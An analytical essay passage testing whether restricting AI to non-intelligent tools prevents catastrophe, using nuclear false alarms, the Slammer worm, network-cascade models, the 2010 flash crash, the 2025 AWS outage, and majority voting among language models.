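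Early on 3 June the display at SAC showed 2 missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the duty controller had ordered the bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Ten minutes after that, the Pentagon's display also showed 200 missiles, then 220 more that had supposedly already landed.

Hart and Goldwater found that officers at every command post decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of an attack, and they differed between posts. SAC still took 33 minutes to end its alert, and during that time an airborne command post took off in the Pacific.

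Three days later, NORAD had installed software to catch the error and was trying to reproduce the fault when it came back, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Defense Secretary Harold Brown admitted in a memo to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), that the software hadn't worked, and he put his trust in the people who read the displays.

Accounts differ on how close this came to disaster. Hart and Goldwater say the country was in no way close to nuclear war, because trained people judged the data at every step and only they could order a response. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". They may both be right, since nobody was about to launch a missile, but bomber crews twice started their engines because of a broken chip.

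*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a minute-by-minute reconstruction, treats the human role as less of a safeguard than the senators did. NORAD gave an all-clear about three minutes after the first reading on 3 June, yet the alert went on for another half an hour. The paper attributes the delay to checklists, which had no entry for a display that nobody trusted. At SAC, the duty officer's standing instruction was to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. People protect against a false reading only where they are free to doubt it, and an officer who follows that instruction to the letter adds little that an automatic link wouldn't.

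After the June alarms, SAC changed the instruction to require duty officers, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's figures with data directly from the sensors. That comparison takes no intelligence either, so a defender of premise 1 could fairly say that better engineering would have prevented the alarms of 1979 and 1980 without smarter machines or people. It is less clear that a second sensor would have settled the case of the Soviet training launch, because those missiles were real.

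Some alarms also call for a judgement about motives. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty near Moscow, received repeated satellite warnings that the United States had launched missiles at the Soviet Union. According to UPI (2019), he correctly judged the warnings to be false. He apparently reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, though the full story is more complicated, according to the 2023 reconstruction. A fixed rule could include a minimum number of missiles, but somebody would have to think of that in advance.

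### Systems that leave people little to do

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, better known as Star Wars. As Bundy describes the plan, satellites would detect Soviet missiles at launch, and X-ray lasers would destroy them before they reached space. This had to happen within seconds, so no person could approve it. Bundy and many other computer scientists objected that the most likely outcome was a false positive that would start the war the system was meant to prevent.

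Bundy doesn't explain how lasers fired at nothing would start a war. Presumably Soviet officers would see American weapons firing and think an attack had begun. Reporters had raised a similar worry with the Pentagon about the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, that Soviet duty officers might react to the American alert with one of their own. According to the National Security Archive, an official said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones but gave no assurance.

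Set beside the actual alarms, the objection looks sound. In 1979 people needed about six minutes to dismiss the false attack, and in 1980 even the quickest all-clear took about three. A defence built to fire within seconds would have fired long before that, if the same false data had reached it. By Bundy's account, scientists at the British Ministry of Defence privately agreed, and the programme quietly turned into something saner. (He also cites the 2010 "flash crash" on the American stock market as a case of fast programs outrunning people.)

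The Soviet Union partly automated nuclear retaliation with a system called Perimeter, which it developed during the 1980s. Soviet planners feared that an American strike would kill the country's leaders before they could order a response. According to the National Security Archive, Perimeter could launch a "semi-automatic" strike under certain conditions, for example if nuclear bombs were exploding and nobody could reach the political or military leadership. A few people in a deep bunker could then launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos.

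On this account, the people in the bunker would make the final decision, so Perimeter wasn't quite the doomsday machine of the film *Dr. Strangelove*. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, was still uneasy that so few people held that decision, with so much automation around them. The system may have been in operation as late as the early 1990s, and outsiders can't say much more until Russia declassifies its records. Perimeter matters for premise 1 because a relay, a simple switch with no intelligence, could replace the people in the bunker.

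### Copying

Somebody has to give a machine authority. A program that copies itself can reach machines whose owners never agreed to run it.

The Slammer worm, also known as Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. A *worm* is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. Slammer was 376 bytes long, about as many characters as a short paragraph, and all it did was send copies of itself to internet addresses chosen at random. When a copy reached a computer with a particular flaw, that computer began to send copies too. Slammer's author even made mistakes in the code that picked the addresses.

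In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) tracked the worm partly by recording all traffic sent to an otherwise unused range of internet addresses. Because the worm chose addresses at random, they could estimate its activity across the whole internet from what reached that small range. In the first minute, the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second.

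Growth of this kind follows the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the number of infected computers, K is the number that the worm can infect, and r is the growth rate at the start. The term rN makes the growth explosive, since more infected computers send more copies. The term in brackets is the share of vulnerable computers that the worm hasn't yet reached. It is close to 1 at first, and it shrinks towards 0 as more and more copies arrive at computers that are already infected. A doubling time of 8.5 seconds gives r = ln 2 / 8.5, or about 0.082 per second. Starting from one computer, the solution is

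N(t) = K / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−rt))

Suppose there are 75,000 vulnerable computers, about as many as Slammer is known to have infected. If nothing slowed the doubling, 16 doublings would give 65,536 infected computers, so 75,000 takes slightly more than 16. At 8.5 seconds each, that is about 138 seconds. The one-second uncertainty in the doubling time puts the answer anywhere between about 121 and 154 seconds. The logistic curve rises at the same speed to begin with and then flattens:

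| Seconds since the first infection | Infected if nothing slows the doubling | Infected on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 133 | 133 |
| 120 | 17,800 | 14,400 |
| 138 | 77,000 | 38,000 |
| 165 | 697,000 | 67,700 |

The curve passes 90 per cent of the vulnerable computers after 165 seconds. The real worm took longer, though still less than ten minutes, because its own traffic slowed its spread. About three minutes after it began, its copies were probing more than 55 million addresses a second, and parts of the internet could carry no more traffic. Moore and colleagues recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half-hour and believed that the true number was higher.

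People responded fast by ordinary standards, and many sites were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour. But *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) points out that even the earliest blocking came long after Slammer had infected nearly every computer it could. Code Red, a 2001 worm that also chose addresses at random, took about 37 minutes to double the number of computers it had infected. At that rate 16 doublings take about ten hours, which gives people time to notice and do something. Slammer was unstoppable because it met the same condition as before, acting faster than anyone could check.

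Slammer carried no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic alone caused airlines to cancel flights, cash machines to fail, and data-entry terminals for emergency calls to go down in Bellevue, Washington. This was well short of a catastrophe. Slammer shows that a program with no intelligence can reach tens of thousands of computers before people can react, but it doesn't show that such a program can kill people. Moore and colleagues thought the effects would probably have been far worse if the worm had carried a destructive payload or attacked more popular software. To cause mass deaths, a worm would also have to reach computers that control something dangerous.

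Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against fast worms have to work automatically, because no administrator could respond in time. But an automatic defence is itself a simple device with authority to act on a reading that may be false. Acting on a correct reading can also do harm. Slammer's traffic was easy to distinguish from other traffic, but if it had travelled as ordinary web traffic, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm did.

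### What is left of the premise

Defenders of premise 1 can reply that the machines in these cases weren't responsible, since people connected the warning computers to the bomber force and a person wrote Slammer. This matters for deciding whom to blame, but it doesn't defend the premise, which is supposed to show that limiting the intelligence of machines prevents catastrophe. If the necessary intelligence can come from the programmer or the general who signed the order, limiting the machines does not remove it.

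They are on firmer ground when they say that an unintelligent machine doesn't adapt to opposition. The chip didn't start producing more believable numbers once officers doubted it. NORAD switched to a backup computer, and that was the end of the fault. Slammer went on sending the same copies after administrators had learned to block them. An intelligent opponent might have tried something else. (Programs that learn might also learn to coordinate with one another, but the limit forbids them.)

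This difference makes most failures of simple machines containable. But it helps only when people have time to oppose the machine, and a nuclear launch would be over before they could. A programmer can also anticipate opposition. Moore and colleagues describe a worm that stops spreading once it has infected everything it can, then lies dormant on 75,000 computers to do its damage later. Adding this behavior takes a few more instructions but no intelligence in the machine.

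People did stop the nuclear alarms, which is encouraging, but there have been too few serious alarms to rule out a small risk in each. Suppose each had a one in a hundred chance of getting past everyone. Over a hundred such alarms, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Nobody knows the real figure, and it can't have been the same every time. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone worse during a political crisis, or if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests. People were able to stop these alarms because the decision to launch was theirs, and limiting AI to non-intelligent tools doesn't require a person to make that decision.

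Premise 1 is therefore false for large-scale disasters. No unintelligent machine has yet caused one through the nuclear command system, but nothing in the mechanism requires intelligence, and the alarms supplied every part of it except a direct connection to the weapons. An unintelligent machine could end humanity this way only if a nuclear war could kill everyone, and that doesn't depend on the intelligence of whatever triggered the war. The premise is most plausible for a lasting loss of control to machines that people are trying to resist, because a machine that can't adapt would have to withstand every attempt to switch it off. Keeping AI to non-intelligent tools may therefore give some protection against machines that counter attempts to stop them. People need a different rule for machines that act before anybody can check them, one that limits what a machine may control and sets how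 long it must wait before acting.

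## How failures spread between connected machines

Inspectors enforcing a rule about what a machine may control would check one machine at a time. They would surely pass a program that updates a list of internet addresses, since the list isn't dangerous. In October 2025, two copies of such a program interfered with each other and took down services including Slack and Snapchat. Neither the machines nor the network had become more intelligent, so premise 2 held. The problem is premise 1, because the connection between the machines created a danger that neither had alone.

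### Unforeseen interactions and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that a combination of two conditions makes accidents inevitable in some systems, however carefully people run them. He developed the idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant.

A system has *interactive complexity* when its parts can affect each other outside the sequence its designers intended. Suppose a railway runs its waiting-room heater and its signals off the same circuit. On a very cold night, the heater overloads the circuit and the signals go dark, which an engineer studying only the signals would not have foreseen.

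The other is *tight coupling*. *When accidents are normal*, an essay on Perrow, quotes his definition, "no slack or buffer or give between two items". If the trains run half an hour apart, the dark signals are a nuisance, because staff can phone the drivers and tell them to go slowly. There may be no time for that if the trains run ninety seconds apart.

People usually respond to an accident by adding a safety device, but Perrow thought this could make matters worse. Ten parts can interact in 45 pairs, and adding two devices raises that to 66. In most of those pairs, the parts will never affect each other, but somebody has to find the pairs where they do. Perrow's example is Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped to cause the 1986 meltdown.

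Perrow's claim that such accidents are "inevitable" is hard to test, because every accident seems to confirm it and a decade without one doesn't refute it. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper on safety engineering, grants that he recognised real difficulties but calls him unnecessarily pessimistic about dealing with them. Air traffic control supports this criticism, because better organisation and equipment seem to have reduced both the interactions and the coupling. Perrow's conditions are still a good guide to where trouble may start, and neither depends on whether the machines are intelligent.

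### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) gives equations for how failures spread between two networks that depend on each other.

Network A might consist of power stations joined by transmission lines, and network B of computers joined by data links. Each computer is partnered with one station, which powers it and takes its instructions from it. A *node*, meaning a station or a computer, works only while its partner works and it has a path to the largest connected part of its own network.

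Suppose a storm destroys some of the stations. Their computers lose power. Other computers still have electricity but have lost their only path to the rest of network B, so they stop too. The stations they controlled then shut down, which cuts off more stations, and those stations' computers lose power. The failures pass back and forth until a round causes no new ones.

Let p be the share of nodes that survive the storm, k the average number of links from a node to others in its own network, and P the share of all nodes still working at the end. If the links are random and both networks have the same k, the equations reduce to

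One network alone: P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

Two interdependent networks: P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

The term in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to the part of the network that still works. In a single network, a node keeps working only if it survives the storm and has such a link. In the interdependent pair of networks, the node's partner must also have such a link, so the term appears twice.

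A single network keeps a large connected part until p falls to 1/k. The interdependent pair collapses when p falls to about 2.4554/k, and just before that a share of about 1.2564/k of all nodes is still working. With four links per node, the single network lasts until only 25 per cent of its nodes survive. The pair collapses at 61 per cent, when 31 per cent of the nodes were working a moment earlier. Solving the equations for k = 4 gives:

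| Nodes that survive the storm | Still working, one network alone | Still working, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 96% |
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |

As long as at least 70 per cent of nodes survive the initial failure, the pair looks only slightly weaker than the single network. When the surviving share falls from 62 to 61 per cent, the share of the pair still working after the failure spreads drops from 37 per cent to zero.

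The collapse is so sudden because the bracket is squared. When P is small, the bracket is close to kP. For one network, the equation becomes P ≈ pkP. This can hold at very small values of P when p is close to 1/k, so the working part can shrink smoothly. For the pair, the right-hand side is close to pk²P², which is far less than P when P is small enough. A small working part can't sustain itself, because too few nodes have the links they need in both networks. The pair therefore keeps a fairly large working part or none at all.

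A single network with a few very well-connected *hubs* usually withstands random failures, because most of them miss the hubs. But in an interdependent pair of networks, a hub's partner may have only one or two links, and when the partner fails, the hub fails too. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, for the same average number of links, a pair is more fragile when the links are spread more unevenly among the nodes.

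Operators might get little warning of a collapse. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) describes simulations of paired networks with 128,000 nodes and damage just past the threshold. The share of working nodes falls, stays almost level for many rounds, and then drops to zero. Someone watching during the level stretch could easily think the worst was over. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks*, a 2025 review, adds that the collapse becomes harder to anticipate as the number of fully coupled systems grows.

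### How far the model fits real machines

In the model, links are random, every node has exactly one partner, and nobody repairs anything. A node also fails completely when it is cut off from the largest connected part of the network, whereas a real town cut off from the national grid may keep its lights on with a local generator.

Many real machines have a backup, so only part of each network depends on the other. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, found that this can turn a sudden collapse into a gradual decline. If every node in network B depends on network A, and both networks have the same, sufficiently high average number of links per node, the decline is gradual when less than about 21 per cent of the nodes in A depend on B. Failures still pass back and forth below that level, but the working part shrinks steadily.

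If the same share q of each network depends on the other, the critical share is

q_c = 1 − (√(2k + 1) − 1)/k

according to Bashan, Berezin and colleagues (2012), in *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks*. With k = 4 this gives 0.5, so backup power for rather more than half the nodes would remove the cliff. But Bashan and colleagues also studied lattices, in which each node has links only to its nearest neighbours, roughly as on a power grid. There the critical share is zero, and any dependence at all makes the collapse abrupt. A lattice alone holds together until 59 per cent of its nodes survive, and a fully interdependent pair fails at 83 per cent.

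The lattice model picks each node's partner at random from anywhere on the map, but a real computer usually gets its power from nearby, so the model's alarming result may not apply to power grids. *Multilayer network science* (2025) reports that experimenters saw the predicted abrupt transition in coupled layers of superconducting material, which is physical evidence that the mathematics is right. It is weak evidence about infrastructure, though, because infrastructure has backup batteries and engineers, and superconductors don't.

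Writers on these models often cite the blackout that hit all of Italy on 28 September 2003. Havlin and colleagues describe a cascade simulated on a map of the Italian power grid and its control computers. One power station fails and disables four computers, three more computers lose contact with the rest, and the failures continue until more than half the system is down. Because the model itself produced this sequence, it illustrates the theory but can't confirm it.

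Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by including the physics of power flow. When a line on a real grid fails, its current shifts to parallel lines, and the next one to overload may be hundreds of miles away. They simulated this on a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes, knocked out 5 per cent of the nodes at random, and varied how many were connected to a communication network.

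Korkali and colleagues tried three designs. In the first, the communication equipment had reliable batteries and never failed in a blackout. In the second, its chance of failing rose with the amount of power lost locally. In both, more connections made the grid sturdier, because a control centre could see which lines were overloaded and cut supply or demand before the lines failed. More connections did harm only in the third design, in which a power station shut down as soon as its communication node failed. They consider that design unrealistic, since engineers try hard to avoid it.

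Buldyrev and colleagues' result is a warning about one kind of connection, in which a machine that loses its partner stops working. If the machine can keep working without its partner, the connection may well be worth having.

The simulation's control centre calculates the best cuts to make, much as a route planner calculates the best route, so a strict reading of the limit might forbid it. The limit would then remove one of the better defences against overload without making the power lines any less vulnerable to it.

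### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The stock-market crash that Bundy mentions was a cascade among trading programs. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate American markets, reconstructed it in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010). The crash began with the E-Mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies.

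At 2:32 p.m. New York time, on a day when prices were already falling, an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Many of the contracts went to high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. These firms rarely hold anything for long, and from about 2:41 their programs were selling too, often to each other.

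This trading raised the volume, so the investment company's program sold faster. In the fourteen seconds up to 2:45:27, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, yet their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Contracts were passing rapidly from one program to another, and hardly anyone was willing to keep them. By then the price had fallen more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

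At 2:45:28 an automatic device at the Chicago exchange stopped all trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

The fall had already reached the stock market, because some traders had bought the cheap contracts and sold the matching shares. Many firms' programs automatically stopped trading when prices moved so sharply. Stopping was a sensible precaution for any one firm, but so many firms did it at once that most of the buyers disappeared. Some orders could then be filled only at *stub quotes*, absurd prices that firms post when the rules require them to quote something. A few shares sold for a cent or less, and others for as much as $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about three o'clock.

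Perrow's conditions fit this closely. The investment company's program treated volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers, and on most days it is. The regulators' lessons, reprinted in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), warn that high volume isn't a reliable sign of this when prices are moving violently. Nobody had planned for programs that would create volume by trading with each other, or had time to notice it happening. Some of those programs were probably quite sophisticated, but the loop required only simple rules, such as "sell 9 per cent of whatever was traded in the last minute".

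### The missing addresses

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers, storage and databases to other companies. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how the company lost the addresses of one of its databases.

The addresses are in the domain name system (DNS), which translates internet names into the numerical addresses of machines. At AWS, a program called the Planner regularly lists the machines that should receive the database's traffic. A second program, the Enactor, copies the latest list into the DNS records. AWS runs three independent copies of the Enactor so that updates continue if one breaks down.

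Late on 19 October, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, and it didn't check again. Meanwhile, another Enactor installed a much newer list, then began to delete old ones. At that moment, the slow Enactor wrote its old list over the new one. The other Enactor then deleted that list because it was out of date, which removed every address for the database in Northern Virginia. The deletion also left the records in a state that none of the Enactors could repair.

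This couldn't have happened with only one Enactor. AWS had added the extra copies as a safeguard, and the failure came from an interaction between them, much as Perrow would have expected.

| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The database's addresses disappear |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers find the fault |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the addresses |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers hold back new work and begin restarting an overloaded server-management system |
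| 5:28 a.m. | Customers can start new servers again, but many of these soon lack network connections |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off a safety device that is taking healthy equipment out of service |
| 1:50 p.m. | New servers start normally |
| 2:20 p.m. | The disruption ends, apart from some later repairs |

The original fault lasted two hours and 37 minutes. The remaining twelve hours of disruption, just over four fifths of the total, came from failures it set off in other systems.

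One of these systems manages AWS's physical servers. It checks in with each server every few minutes to renew a kind of lease, and it needs the database to do so. During the night the leases ran out. When the database came back, the system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that renewals timed out and went back into the queue.

Simple arithmetic shows why a restart can be harder than normal running. If a system has a backlog of B requests, can handle c per minute and receives a per minute, it needs

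t = B/(c − a)

minutes to catch up. Suppose it can handle 100 requests a minute and usually gets 90. A stoppage of 150 minutes leaves a backlog of 13,500. With only 10 a minute to spare, the system needs 1,350 minutes to clear it, or more than 22 hours. If failed requests return to the queue and push a above c, the system never catches up. This is roughly what happened to the leases until engineers held back new work.

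Later, new servers went into service before their network connections were ready. They failed an automatic health check, dropped out, passed the next check and came back. This switching overloaded the checking system, and the resulting delays triggered a device that moves traffic away from faulty sites. The device took healthy equipment out of service, leaving some customers without enough equipment to carry their traffic.

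This is the company's own account, but outside monitoring is broadly consistent with it. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) reports that the disruption lasted over 15 hours and affected services including Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat. AWS promises a public summary after every major incident, and in July 2026 this one was still at the top of its list.

### How well the remedies work

The five-second pause has the best evidence behind it. CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange, testified that the E-Mini stopped falling at the moment of the pause, while the stock market, which had no such device, kept falling. CME had an interest in promoting its own product, but slides that CFTC and SEC (2010) staff presented later that month also date the rebound to the pause. The investment company's program kept selling until about 2:51 p.m., while prices rose. This suggests that the pause broke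 the loop between the programs, and that prices could recover before the large seller finished.

The exchange's pause helped because it stopped buyers and sellers together, and they came back together. The firms' own pauses did so much damage because the firms withdrew one by one from a market that was still open, and each withdrawal left fewer buyers for everyone else's sales.

American exchanges already had *circuit breakers*, rules that halt all share trading after a very large fall, but the fall on 6 May did not trigger them. Within months the SEC approved a breaker for single shares, which paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 per cent in the previous five minutes. In 2012 the exchanges revised the market-wide rules. Trading now stops for fifteen minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 per cent below,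 unless the fall comes late in the afternoon. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

These breakers halted the market on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On 16 March the index reached the 7 per cent limit one second after the market opened. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. The group consisted of exchanges and the industry's regulatory body, with advisers from trading and investment firms, so the industry was largely judging its own work.

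The index still ended the four days down 7.6, 9.5, 12 and 5.2 per cent, so on three of them it closed below the level that had triggered the halt. Investors had good reasons to sell in March 2020, so these losses don't mean the breakers failed. A pause can interrupt programs that are reacting to each other, but it can't do much about selling caused by a pandemic.

A circuit breaker can also depend on the network it protects. The market-wide breakers use a single company's calculation of the S&P 500, and the working group asked for a second, independent calculation.

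*Separation* means dividing a network so that a failure in one part can't spread to the others. AWS is divided into regions, and customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still use them, although the copies fell out of sync with Northern Virginia. AWS ran the Planner and Enactor worldwide, but the database lost its addresses in only one region. AWS afterwards switched both off everywhere until it could fix the flaw.

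But the regions were not fully separate. Some customers couldn't sign in to regions that were working normally. Redshift, a data analysis service, rejected certain users in every region for about an hour and a half because it relied on a function in Northern Virginia to look them up. The engineers who built that link presumably didn't think of it as connecting the regions.

*Spare capacity* shortens the recovery, because t in the formula above depends on c − a. If the system in the example could handle 180 requests a minute, it would clear its backlog in two and a half hours. Few companies want to pay for twice the machinery they normally use. AWS chose cheaper measures. One of them limits how much capacity a load balancer, a device that shares traffic among machines, can remove when its health checks fail.

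*Manual fallback* ended the outage. Engineers restored the addresses, restarted the server-management system and switched off the device that was removing healthy equipment. But AWS had no established procedure for the queue of leases, and engineers tried several fixes before one worked, nearly two hours after the database came back. Earlier in the night, they also had to repair some of their own tools before they could continue the recovery. People can take over from failed machines only if their tools don't depend on those machines and if everyone else can wait for the repair.

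### From lost services to lost lives

Perrow was mainly interested in much graver accidents. According to *Book Review*, he wrote about enterprises that could kill hundreds of people at once, or shorten or cripple the lives of thousands or millions. The flash crash and the AWS outage were minor by that standard. Share prices recovered within half an hour of the crash, and the outage delayed people's messages by a day. Apart from the false alarms in nuclear warning systems, no known cascade of machine failures has come close to threatening humanity.

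The customers of a failed service can usually wait. People start to die when

t_repair > t_reserve

where t_repair is the time it takes to restore something they need to live, and t_reserve is how long they can manage without it. A hospital with three days of generator fuel can survive a blackout of fifteen hours. After a week without power or deliveries, its patients would be in grave danger.

A cascade could make this worse by slowing repairs. Havlin and colleagues list oil, transport, gas, water, telecommunications and electric power as systems that depend on one another. Repair crews need fuel for their trucks, filling stations need electricity for their pumps, and dispatchers need telephones to reach the crews. AWS's engineers had this problem on a small scale when they had to fix their own tools first.

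To kill millions of people, a cascade would have to disable several of these systems together and keep them down for longer than supplies of food, water and medicine last. It would also have to cover a very wide area, because regions that still have power can send help. Even without intelligent machines, this could happen if operators put the power and water of whole continents under one tightly coupled control system, or if they used the same flawed software everywhere and some event triggered the flaw everywhere within a few days.

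Extinction is much less likely. A cascade stops when nothing left depends on what has already failed, and it doesn't target survivors. Some people grow their own food and draw their own water, and many others would learn to. The exception, as with the false alarms, is a cascade that reaches nuclear weapons. Cascades therefore add to the case against premise 1 for disasters, though no cascade of failing machines has yet killed people on that scale. They add little to the case against the narrower claim about survival.

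Regulators could reduce the danger without defining intelligence. They could require vital machines to keep running when they lose their connections, cap the share of them that depends on any one outside system, and set minimum reserves of fuel and water. The limit on intelligence requires none of this, since machines within the limit may still depend on each other in any way their owners like. It could even lead to more connections, because a company that can't build one capable program may try to do the same work by connecting many simple ones.

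## How limited machines combine into a capable whole

Premise 2, the claim that a network of machines below the limit is itself below the limit, is flawed, and three machines hardly more complicated than a light switch are enough to show why. The premise sounds reasonable because some machines gain no ability when combined. A thousand traffic lights on timers, for example, are no better at chess than one.

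### From switches to computers

A *threshold unit* is a device with several inputs and one output, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on). It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a fixed threshold. It doesn't learn or plan, so it is a clear example of a non-intelligent tool.

Suppose a staircase light has one switch at the bottom and one at the top. The light should be on when exactly one switch is up, so that flipping either switch always changes it. No single threshold unit can control this light. Such a unit adds the weights of the switches that are up, v and w, and turns the light on if the total reaches a threshold t. The light must be on when only one switch is up, so v ≥ t and w ≥ t. It must be off when both are down, so t > 0. But then v + w ≥ 2t > t, so the unit also turns the light on when both switches are up.

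Three units together can detect when exactly one of two switches is up. An OR unit turns on if at least one switch is up (weights 1 and 1, threshold 1). A NOT-AND unit turns on unless both are up (weights −1 and −1, threshold −1). An AND unit takes the outputs of these two units and turns on only if both are on (weights 1 and 1, threshold 2).

| Bottom switch | Top switch | OR | NOT-AND | AND of these two (the light) |
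|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The method works for any table of inputs and outputs. An engineer can assign one unit to each row where the output should be 1, set its weights so that it switches on for that row only, and feed all these units into an OR unit. The staircase circuit also gives the last digit of the sum of two binary digits, and an AND unit gives the digit to carry, so a chain of such circuits can add numbers of any length. Two NOT-AND units that feed their outputs into each other form a memory, holding a 0 or a 1 until an input changes it. With enough of these parts and a clock to keep the steps in order, the engineer can build a computer that runs any program its memory can hold. Real computers work in much the same way, with transistors as the switches.

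Premise 2 is therefore false if a program on an ordinary computer can be intelligent. AlphaGo ran on switches, none of which could play Go. Someone could defend the premise by claiming that no program can be intelligent, but then limiting AI to non-intelligent tools wouldn't forbid AlphaGo or any other program.

A defender might answer that "machine" means a complete product, such as a server, and that nobody proposed to inspect transistors. This doesn't help much. Running a trained language model consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding numbers. A company could spread the work over a thousand servers, each of which multiplies whatever arrives by a stored list of numbers and sends on the totals. An inspector who examined any one of them would find a calculator, yet the thousand calculators together would answer questions on any subject. (The stored numbers have to come from training,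 which the limit forbids. But training is arithmetic too, and the company could divide it up in the same way.)

So limiting what each part can do doesn't limit what the whole network can do. But a network doesn't necessarily become intelligent just by growing. A truth table with ten binary inputs has 1,024 rows, and there are 2^1024 ways to fill in its outputs, a number with 309 digits. Very few of those tables are useful, and random wiring is very unlikely to produce a particular one. Something has to organise the network. A designer can work out the wiring, a training process can adjust the weights until the outputs are right, or selection can keep the arrangements that work and discard the others.

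The strict proposal rules out training, but engineers could still design systems of simple programs, and companies could still try many combinations and keep the profitable ones. A million timers that merely share a network have not been organised in either way, so the original claim is right about them.

### Reliable wholes from unreliable parts

Limited machines also make mistakes, and the longer the task, the more likely an error becomes. If a task has 1,000 steps and a machine gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, its chance of finishing without an error is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 per cent.

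Suppose instead that three independent machines attempt each step and the majority answer counts. If p is the chance that one machine is right, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is the chance that all three are right plus the chance that exactly two are. For p = 0.99 this comes to 0.9997.

| Machines voting at each step | Chance of an error at one step | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps without error |
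|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.004% |
| 3 | about 1 in 3,400 | 74% |
| 5 | about 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

Each machine is no better than before. Voting helps only if each is right more than half the time, since three machines that are each right 40 per cent of the time produce a correct majority only 35 per cent of the time.

It also requires them to make different mistakes. If there is a one in a thousand chance at each step that all the machines share a flaw and give the same wrong answer, the chance of finishing can't exceed 0.999^1000, or 37 per cent, whether three machines vote or three million. A standard formula, which *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) applies to language models, gives the number of independent voters that N correlated voters are worth:

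N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two voters, which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. With ρ = 0.1, fifteen voters are worth about six independent ones, and a million are worth slightly fewer than ten. When voters are correlated, adding more no longer guarantees a more reliable majority, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out.

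Language models' errors are far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same option 60 per cent of the time on average, against the 33 per cent that random choice would give. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even between models from different companies.

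*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) gives an idea of how much accuracy can be lost by combining models through a vote. A majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3 per cent of its legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the fifteen had the right answer, but the vote did not always select it.

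### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried voting on a much longer task. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves. In earlier tests, leading language models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (at most 63 moves) but failed almost completely with more. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves.

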